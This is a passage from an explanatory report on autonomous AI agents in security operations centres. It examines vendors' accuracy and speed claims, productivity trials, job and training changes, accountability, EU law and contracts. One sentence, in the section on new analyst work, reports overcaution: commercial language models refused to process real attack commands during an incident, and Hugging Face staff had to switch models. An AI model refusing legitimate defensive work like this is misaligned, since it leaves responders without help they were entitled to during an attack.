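| Catches every attack | 100 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 98% |
| Catches half the attacks | 50 of 100 | 150 of 9,900 | 98% |

The useless program agrees with the analyst most often. The other two agree with the analyst equally often, although one misses 50 attacks and the other misses none. A buyer needs to know the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless alerts wrongly flagged. Tsegai and colleagues reported both figures for AIDA.

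CrowdStrike's 98% agreement with the analyst would be much more impressive if many more of the alerts were real attacks. If half the alerts were real attacks, a program that called every alert harmless would agree with the analyst only half the time.

Analysts also make mistakes. CrowdStrike trained its agent on millions of triage decisions, working with the same team that it used for the comparison. If those analysts habitually dismiss some kind of attack, the agent may learn to dismiss it too, and the shared mistake will count as agreement. Target's security staff decided in 2013 that the alerts needed no immediate follow-up, and software that copied them would have made the same decision. Agreement would also rise if analysts saw the agent's verdict before deciding, because people tend to go along with it.

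Even a 2% disagreement rate can mean many disputed decisions. CrowdStrike quotes the research firm IDC as saying that CrowdStrike's AI workflows make more than 10,000 triage decisions a day. If an analyst would have decided 2% of those differently, that is about 200 disagreements a day. Cases where the agent dismissed a real attack matter far more than those where it was too cautious.

### What does 99% precision leave out?

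Microsoft's figure is a stronger claim because it measures precision, the share of a system's detections that are correct, which a low base rate usually reduces. If Defender really reaches 99%, it is far above the earlier example's thresholds of 2% for locking an account and 30% for isolating a production server.

Precision does not count missed attacks. If Defender flags 100 attacks and 99 are real, its precision is 99% whether customers suffered 110 attacks or 1,000. It probably achieves such high precision by acting only on clear cases. This is sensible when a mistake would be very disruptive, but a SOC might want software to lock accounts on much weaker evidence.

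Microsoft describes the 99% as the precision of its detectors, which does not necessarily mean that 99% of the isolated computers and disabled accounts were the right ones. A detection can be correct while the response is wrong. For example, models in the OpenSec simulator isolated the wrong computer while an attack was under way.

Microsoft decides which detections were correct by combining machine-learning results, correlations between its products, and experts' judgement. Defender also uses machine learning and correlation to trigger actions, so the same error could affect both an action and its assessment. Customers provide some check, because employees complain when software disables the wrong accounts, but missed attacks are easier to overlook.

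Microsoft says it first tests detectors in a mode that records what they would do without taking action, then releases them gradually. If it does this for every change, it is much less likely to repeat an accident like the deleted shortcuts of January 2023.

### What do the response times measure?

The companies' times look similar, but they measure different things.

| Company | Time | From | To | Which cases |
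|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 128 seconds | First high-severity alert | Computer isolated | One attack on one customer |
| CrowdStrike | 1 minute (median) | First detection | Attack contained | Threats on customers' computers, including those that analysts contained |
| Sophos | 89 seconds | Case created | Automated response complete | Only cases that AI may resolve |
| Google | 60 seconds, instead of 30 minutes | Start of analysis | End of analysis | A typical alert |

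None of these times includes the period before detection. In Microsoft's example, an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, an employee opened a malicious file. Defender raised an alert at 09:23:20, took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the computer, and completed the isolation 26 seconds later. The timeline in Microsoft's post puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the malicious code may have run for up to 53 minutes before the alert. Another table in the post puts the opening at about 09:23:20, in which case the attacker would have had only about two minutes before the computer was isolated.

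Microsoft says that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and set up lasting access. That is plausible because the malicious code was already running. But one case is not enough to tell how often the delay would have mattered, and Microsoft presumably chose one that went well.

A SOC can close cases faster without stopping more attacks, because the time saved may come only from easy cases. Suppose a SOC handles 100 cases. Analysts close 52 obvious ones in ten minutes each and need two hours for each of the other 48, which include the only real break-in. An AI agent then takes over the obvious cases and closes each in 89 seconds. The median time falls from ten minutes to 89 seconds, but the break-in still takes two hours to close. The agent also frees nearly nine hours of analysts' time, which might help them catch the attacker, but the median would be 89 seconds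 whether or not they did.

Wrong closures also count toward the average time to close an alert. If the agent closes the alert about the clerk's foreign login in a minute, the average improves even though the attacker is still reading her email.

Sophos's 52% depends on what it counts as a case. If Sophos doubled its number of cases by adding trivial ones that AI closed, the share closed by AI would rise from 52% to 76%, but Sophos would not stop any more attacks.

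CrowdStrike says its triage agent saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average. It calculated this by multiplying the number of alerts the agent triaged by five minutes, so 40 hours corresponds to 480 alerts. This assumes that analysts would have spent five minutes on every alert and now spend no time checking the results. If they spent one minute checking each result, the saving would fall to 32 hours.

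Google's figures imply that its agent saved 29 minutes on each of 5 million alerts, or about 2.4 million hours. But when Google Cloud opened the agent to public testing, it said the agent could process alerts "that might otherwise go untriaged". The agent saves no analyst time on alerts that no analyst would have triaged. The benefit is that it now examines them, which may be worth more than the hours if its verdicts are right.

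SOCs outside these companies have similar problems measuring their work. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that the most common measure was the number of incidents handled, which 70% of respondents reported. Crowley points out that a rising count could mean that the SOC is improving or that it faces more attacks. He recommends measuring the time from detection to containment, how thoroughly staff remove the attacker, and how many incidents the organisation could have avoided.

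A company with thousands of customers could test directly whether automatic containment prevents damage. Microsoft already releases new detectors gradually. It could choose at random which customers get a new detector first, then compare how many in each group lose data or have files locked over the next few months. Serious attacks are rare, so the test would need many customers, which Microsoft and Sophos have.

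### Microsoft's productivity studies

Microsoft has published more careful research on whether AI helps people work faster and more accurately. Most of it concerns Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts, writes log searches and suggests responses. It does not contain attacks by itself.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compares 89 organisations that started using Copilot with 88 that did not, matched on characteristics such as industry, country and the Microsoft security products they owned. It uses data from 95,522 real incidents between March and August 2024. The study measures how resolution times changed in each group after the first group adopted Copilot, then compares the two changes.

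| Time since adoption | Change in resolution time compared with non-users | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 3% longer | 0.82 |
| Second month | 13% shorter | 0.40 |
| Third month or later | 30% shorter | 0.049 |

Only the last result is statistically significant, and barely so. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about 51%. The delay might mean that organisations need time to learn to use Copilot, as the researchers suggest. They also acknowledge that adopters may have had other advantages, such as a larger budget that paid for both Copilot and more analysts.

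The main analysis includes only incidents that staff resolved within 12 hours of opening them. This limit is reasonable for studying routine work, but it excludes most serious break-ins, which can take weeks to investigate. Extending the limit to two days gave a similar estimate, 32%, but the result was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study did not measure whether analysts resolved the incidents correctly.

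Microsoft's randomised trials give better evidence of cause and effect because they assign the AI at random. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an agent that helps administrators manage the rules for who may log in and under what conditions. Among 162 administrators, those with the agent were 48% more accurate and finished 43% faster. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) found that administrators with Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. Both trials tested AI that assisted people, and the participants were administrators, not SOC analysts.

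The phishing trial with 167 analysts comes closest to testing autonomous action. Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and that analysts see only the rest. In the trial, analysts reviewed all 25 emails in their queues, so Bono combined their results on the flagged emails with the agent's classifications of the others.

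About 83% of the gain comes from analysts having fewer emails to open, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. In the original sample, 12% of emails were malicious, so an analyst without AI had to open about eight emails to find each malicious one. An agent that made no mistakes would pass her only the malicious emails. Most of the gain therefore depends on letting the agent close emails without review.

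The gain of 6.5 times also depends on the agent making no mistakes, as it made none on the 93 emails in that sample. Bono calculated a smaller but still large gain of 3.1 times for an agent that misses 20% of malicious emails and is correct on 80% of the emails it flags, in a queue where 20% of emails are malicious.

But analysts who find more attacks per minute can still find fewer overall. Of 100 malicious emails, the less accurate agent would wrongly close 20, and analysts would recognise 88% of the other 80, so they would catch about 70. Analysts without AI caught 79%. After allowing for differences in experience, Bono estimates a statistically insignificant gap of 4 percentage points, and he concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. However, the data are consistent with anything from about 15 points fewer attacks caught to 8 points more, so a serious loss of protection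 remains possible.

The same numbers offer some support for autonomy. Analysts dismissed 12% of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged, so the agent alone would have caught more attacks than the agent and analyst together. A SOC could quarantine every flagged email immediately and have an analyst release the harmless ones, but the analyst would need strong evidence before releasing one.

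### How many SOCs use AI in production?

Survey questions about "using AI" can cover very different activities. Of the 79% of Crowley's respondents who use AI or machine learning, more than half (43% of the whole sample) do so outside any defined workflow, which could mean an analyst pasting a command into a chatbot. The other 21% of the sample either worked where these tools were prohibited or did not know. This question did not cover whether the tools acted without approval, and machine learning includes older methods that many detection tools have used for years.

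SOC analysts were the largest group of respondents in Crowley's survey (86 people), and the most common industry was cybersecurity (81). These respondents may use AI more than people at ordinary companies do. The security company Horizon3.ai sponsored the survey, but SANS plans to release the anonymised responses so that others can check the analysis.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that in Prophet Security's 2026 survey of 250 people, 40% already use AI in production in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have ruled it out. The earlier figures on how much freedom teams give AI apply only to that 40%, so only about 17% of the whole sample let AI act without approval in at least some cases, and about 5% let it carry out medium-risk actions.

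Many of the trials may never lead to regular use. For three years running, more SOCs in Crowley's surveys have planned to move to cloud-based services than have done so. Kohgadai also reports that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools have scrapped or replaced them. Prophet Security sells an alternative to in-house tools, so it has an interest in publicising that result.

Teams that use AI disagree about how much it helps. In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of those using it said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. The *SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report*, which surveyed about 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March 2026, had less favourable results. According to CyberSensus, 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none. CyberSensus calls these numbers "not encouraging", but the last group combines SOCs that benefited a little with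 those that didn't benefit at all. A SOC could also belong to both the 72% and the 71% if its analysts investigate faster but its managers can't tell whether they catch more attacks.

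## How do jobs, training and responsibility change?

When an AI agent closes most of a SOC's alerts, people do less triage and spend more time writing detection rules and exceptions, giving the agent facts about the organisation that it can't find on its own, testing new versions of it, auditing the cases it has closed, and taking over when it fails.

The table estimates the effect on a SOC with 200 filtered alerts a day. It assumes that analysts used to spend 15 minutes on each alert, and that the agent now closes 180 and passes the 20 hardest to analysts, who spend 45 minutes on each. Analysts also audit 20 of the closed alerts a day. The other figures are invented.

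| Work | Hours a day before the agent | Hours a day with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Triaging and investigating alerts | 50 | 15 |
| Writing detections, rules and exceptions | 4 | 8 |
| Testing the agent | 0 | 4 |
| Auditing closed cases | 0 | 5 |
| Practising for failures | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 54 | 34 |

Time spent on alerts falls by 70%, but total hours fall by only 37%. A SOC with fewer alerts would save a smaller share, because testing an agent takes about as long for 50 alerts a day as for 200. A beginner could have done much of the original 50 hours of work, but most of the new work needs experience.

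At the university SOC, analysts knew that students often used a service the agent treated as suspicious. Someone has to write down this kind of local knowledge and notice when it stops being true. Testing also has to continue, because vendors keep changing their models. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an agent's decisions. People who take over in a crisis may have to do more than investigate by hand. When commercial models refused to process real attack commands, Hugging Face's staff had to get a different model running during the incident.

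### Has AI removed SOC jobs?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that jobs are changing, but not that AI has eliminated many of them. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) summarises a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters, in which 49% named less manual analysis as an effect of AI and 16% named reduced headcount. The chart in the full report, SANS | GIAC's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), puts reduced headcount at 18%. Respondents could choose at most three effects, so some whose organisations cut staff may have named other effects.

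The survey also gives a figure of 32% for SOC and security analysts, taken from a chart of roles in which AI is changing the mix of tasks. SANS's summary says these analysts "lead reductions at 32%", but a SOC whose analysts now check an agent's reports would fit the chart's description without having lost anyone. SANS's own speakers also said the reductions could include hiring freezes as well as layoffs (SC Media, 2026). The 32% therefore doesn't measure the share of analysts who lost their jobs or the share of SOCs that dismissed analysts.

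Companies also cut staff for other reasons. ISC2 (2025), a membership and certification body, surveyed 16,029 security professionals. Layoffs affected 24% of their organisations and budget cuts affected 36%, both down one percentage point from the year before. ISC2 linked these figures to economic conditions.

Hiring data are a clearer sign that beginners may have a harder time. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Cisco-led research into job adverts in the G7 countries up to March 2026. Adverts with senior titles grew by 65%, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. The data cover all of cybersecurity, and an advert doesn't always lead to a hire.

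Employers have little trouble finding beginners. Only 4% of respondents to the SANS survey found entry-level jobs the hardest to fill, compared with 27% for jobs requiring at least 15 years' experience. Jay Bhalodia, who runs a cybersecurity team of over 100 at Microsoft, told SANS | GIAC that a vacancy there used to attract about 20 applications and now attracts 200 or more.

ISC2 (2026) asked 856 professionals who use AI at work how their jobs had changed. Over the past year, 63% had spent more time reviewing AI output, while 35% had done less hands-on work, 32% had done more and 33% had seen no change. 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level jobs and 53% said it was creating new ones, so at least 9% said both.

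Some employers have described how they are changing security jobs, but without giving staffing numbers. Bayer, the pharmaceutical and agricultural company, is automating level 1 work, and its head of security, Kevin Jones, told SANS | GIAC that analysts would move up to managing agents. Sophos says AI has freed its investigators to develop new detection techniques. Employers in the same survey have also created jobs such as AI security engineer and AI governance analyst, but many of the people in these jobs probably protect the company's own AI systems rather than supervise agents in a SOC.

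Crowley expects SOCs to want generalist analysts with strong AI skills, but says hiring data do not show this yet. SOCs still ask for SIEM skills more often than any other technology skill. In *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC*, Gartner forecasts that by 2028 security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts, or six engineers for every four analysts. Gartner also expects the level 1 job to become checking cases that AI has handled. The profession is still working out what the new jobs are. In October 2026, ISC2 launched a coalition to map future careers in AI security (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*).

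### How do people learn a job the machine does?

A junior analyst who triages 30 alerts a day sees about 6,600 in a working year. If 1% are real attacks, she sees 66 of them. She also learns what is normal at her company, such as which employees travel, when the backups run and which old programs the finance department still uses. Years later, as a SOC manager, she needs this knowledge to decide which computers an agent may isolate. If the agent had handled those alerts, she might have seen only its summaries.

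SANS | GIAC calls the loss of this training an "emerging hypothesis", which is fair. It says the change alters how people build skills but doesn't close the route into the profession. Bhalodia, of Microsoft, is more worried. He says the main risk is using AI to automate the work that develops junior staff instead of helping them learn from it faster. Microsoft sells AI security tools, so he has little reason to exaggerate this risk.

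A SOC that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would not run short of experts it had trained itself until about 2032, since Casoria and colleagues match level 3 analysts to six or more years of experience. Until then, it could save money and recruit experienced people from other SOCs. This works for one company, but if every company does it, there will eventually be nobody to recruit. A small SOC that trains juniors pays the full cost and may then lose them to a richer competitor.

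Gartner analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard expect a shortage much sooner. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, they forecast that a third of senior SOC jobs will be vacant by 2028. A lack of junior hiring in 2026 can't be the main cause, because most people who will be senior in 2028 started by about 2022. If the forecast is right, the vacancies must mostly have other causes, such as growing demand for senior staff or experienced people leaving.

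### A tutor or a crutch?

Thurner and colleagues heard opposite views about how language models affect learners. A4, an analyst, had not seen skills fade but expected them to as people got used to the models, and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" A4 feared that a SOC would produce a generation that could not work without the models.

M1, a head of security, said their company already trains new employees with a language model that draws on company documents, especially at an office in India with high staff turnover. The model writes training material by topic and skill level and generates new test questions so that employees can't memorise old ones. Employees earn badges for the skills they demonstrate. M1 said onboarding was "much faster" but gave no figures.

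M1 and A4 could both be right, because M1 was describing how soon a recruit can start work and A4 was describing how well the recruit could work without the model several years later. A recruit who becomes productive in three weeks instead of eight may still be unable to work without the model. To settle the disagreement, somebody would have to train two groups of recruits, one with the model and one without, then have both investigate the same incidents unaided.

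In a similar experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results. Investigating incidents differs from learning mathematics, but the result suggests that a SOC should worry more about a tool that gives juniors a verdict than about one that quizzes them, as M1's does.

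E7, an engineer, described how their SOC's searchable knowledge base, which has a language model, could give senior staff more time for other work if juniors ask it questions instead. But seniors also learn from those questions what juniors have misunderstood. A SOC could keep some of this contact by having a senior and a junior discuss a few of the junior's cases each week.

### Gartner's forecast and the missing measurements

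Nation Thailand reports Gartner's prediction that 75% of SOC teams will see their foundational analysis skills erode by 2030, as companies use automation to cut costs. Gartner sells the full research to clients. The public abstract, by Shoard, lists skill degradation as a risk of automating a SOC, alongside over-reliance and misallocated budgets, but doesn't include the 75% forecast or the method behind it. The summary of Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025) also mentions "eroding security skills" without a figure.

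Even with the method, the forecast would be hard to check, because "erosion" could count both a team in which one analyst has become slightly slower at writing searches and a team that can no longer investigate anything by hand. Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword* predicts that half of enterprises will face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical jobs by 2030, but that prediction covers all kinds of work and isn't evidence about analysts.

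No published study seems to have measured whether SOC analysts lose skills after working with AI agents. The closest evidence is opinion from ISC2's 2026 survey, in which 62% of respondents did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills and 26% thought it had. People can lose skills they still need, so the survey doesn't test Gartner's forecast.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for finding growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result makes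 A4's prediction more plausible, because these were experts and the change took only months.

A SOC could easily make the same measurement. Each analyst would investigate ten old incidents without help before the SOC introduces an agent, then ten others of similar difficulty a year later. Almost all SOCs that already use an agent can no longer take the first measurement, but they can still test new recruits.

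### Rotation and manual drills

SANS | GIAC recommends structured mentoring and on-the-job rotation as the approaches with the highest return, though its survey did not test whether people who rotated learned more. Rotation may help a SOC keep its staff. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 11% said regularly changing people's roles was the most effective way to keep staff, behind meaningful work (26%), career progression (24%), training (16%) and money (14%). Rotation could also contribute to the first three of these.

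Rotation alone would restore only part of the practice that automation removes. Suppose an analyst spends one week in six triaging alerts by hand, without seeing the agent's answers. She would handle about 1,100 alerts a year instead of 6,600, and see about 11 real attacks instead of 66. Investigating one old incident every working week would add about 45, bringing her total to about 56. The SOC could choose incidents she had not met, which would give her a better variety. She would still lose some of the local knowledge that comes from handling thousands of harmless alerts.

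Juniors can get some of it by auditing closed cases without seeing the agent's verdict. In the table's SOC, 20 audits a day would give juniors five hours of this work. Juniors make more mistakes than seniors, so a senior would have to review every case where the junior and the agent disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed. Auditing would then take more than five hours a day, but it would also train the juniors.

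Aviation research suggests that drills should concentrate on reasoning more than on manual steps. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, an analyst probably won't forget how to lock an account. She is more likely to lose the habit of asking what else the attacker could have reached, so a drill should start with an alert and no suggested searches.

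A SOC should also practise working without the agent. The SOC in the table now has 34 hours of staff time a day, but its alerts would need 50 hours without the agent. Even if everyone dropped their other duties, they would leave about a third of the alerts unopened, so they need to practise choosing which ones to ignore. A simple scoring method like the one Uetz and colleagues tested could help, because it runs without a language model.

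### Who answers for an action that nobody approved?

Suppose the clerk's company has a rule that an agent may isolate any infected laptop. On payday, the agent isolates the laptop that is about to send out the payroll, so the company pays its staff a day late. M2, another head of security in Thurner and colleagues' study, asked who is responsible in such cases: "The analyst? The SOC manager? The CISO [chief information security officer]? The vendor?" M2 added that customers hit by ransomware would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology.

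In ISC2's 2026 survey, 50% of respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an action recommended by AI turns out to be wrong. Another 21% said accountability depends on how serious the mistake was, 10% said it was ambiguous, and 8% said nobody clearly owned the problem. Most respondents (89%) had seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes at their organisation.

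But the question was about *recommended* actions, which a person could have rejected, and nobody could reject the isolation of the payroll laptop. The "human decision-maker" might be the manager who approved the rule in January or the analyst on duty, who learned about the isolation from the finance director. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. Mellen's view that the analyst is responsible for the result makes sense only if the analyst checks every action first.

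It is fairer to ask who could have prevented the mistake, and the answer depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The rule covered every laptop, including those in finance | The manager who approved the rule |
| The rule excluded payroll machines, but nobody had recorded that this was one | Whoever maintains the list of computers |
| The vendor changed the model, which began to mistake payroll software for malware | The vendor, and the SOC if it had notice and did not test the new version |
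| The agent alerted an analyst who had time to reconnect the laptop and didn't | The analyst |
| A hired SOC let the agent act on machines that the customer had excluded | The hired SOC |

A company can work this out afterwards only if it records, for each action, which versions of the rule and the model were in use, what evidence the agent had, and whom the agent notified.

### What do the law and official guidance require?

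Practitioners in the EU gave Thurner and colleagues contradictory accounts of the law. One practitioner (A4) believed there were no regulations, while an engineer (E2) considered the regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation, but both were wrong about the two main EU laws.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not qualify as safety components. An agent that only defends an electricity company's network is therefore not high-risk on this ground, and the Act's oversight rules do not require a person to approve its decision before it locks an account.

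This exclusion has limits. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding. Because of the word "solely", an agent that defends the network and also helps run the power supply might not qualify. An agent could also be high-risk for another reason, for example if an employer used it to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour at work.

Under Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, a company's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee how the company carries them out, and take training. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the company breaks its duties. According to the SANS Institute, fines can reach €10 million or 2% of global turnover. NIS2 doesn't require a person to approve each response, so directors can let software lock accounts. But they still have a duty to oversee security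 when software or a hired SOC makes the decisions. The directive also covers companies that provide managed security services, so a hired SOC has duties of its own.

The directive requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. If an agent identifies a break-in on Monday night and the manager reads about it on Friday, the company may have missed the deadline. The directive doesn't specify whether an agent's finding makes the company aware, so the safest policy is for the agent to notify a person at once about anything that might be significant, even if it has already contained the attack.

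Official guidance is less specific about who is responsible. In December 2025 the US standards agency NIST published a draft profile on cybersecurity and AI, which covers using AI for defence as one of its three areas. The profile is voluntary and does not assign liability for mistakes. The same month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. An agent that can isolate a water company's control system should therefore have much less freedom than one that can lock a clerk's email account, even if the AI Act treats neither as high-risk.

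### What do contracts say?

Contracts often leave the customer with most of the loss. Delta Air Lines said the failed CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost it more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said their contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed it to pursue a claim of gross negligence, to which such caps often do not apply. If a vendor's agent isolated an airline's servers by mistake, the airline could face a similar dispute over who pays.

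Some providers offer a warranty, but it may not cover losses caused by the provider's own mistaken response. Sophos has advertised up to $1 million towards response costs for customers of its top monitoring service who suffer a breach. This helps if Sophos misses an attack, but not if the service isolates a healthy server and stops the customer's sales.

Customers and providers can also disagree about what the provider agreed to do. In July 2025 the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued the IT company Cognizant for about $380 million, alleging that Cognizant's help-desk staff had given employees' passwords to an attacker without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage its security. A software agent with permission to reset passwords could cause the same dispute.

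Before the agent acts, a company that hires an autonomous SOC should have a contract that lists the actions the agent may take and the systems it must leave alone. The contract should also require the provider to give notice before changing the model, give the customer access to the records of each action, and specify who pays if the agent wrongly isolates a system or misses an attack. If the provider has to cover those costs, it will probably charge more or ask that the agent be allowed fewer actions.
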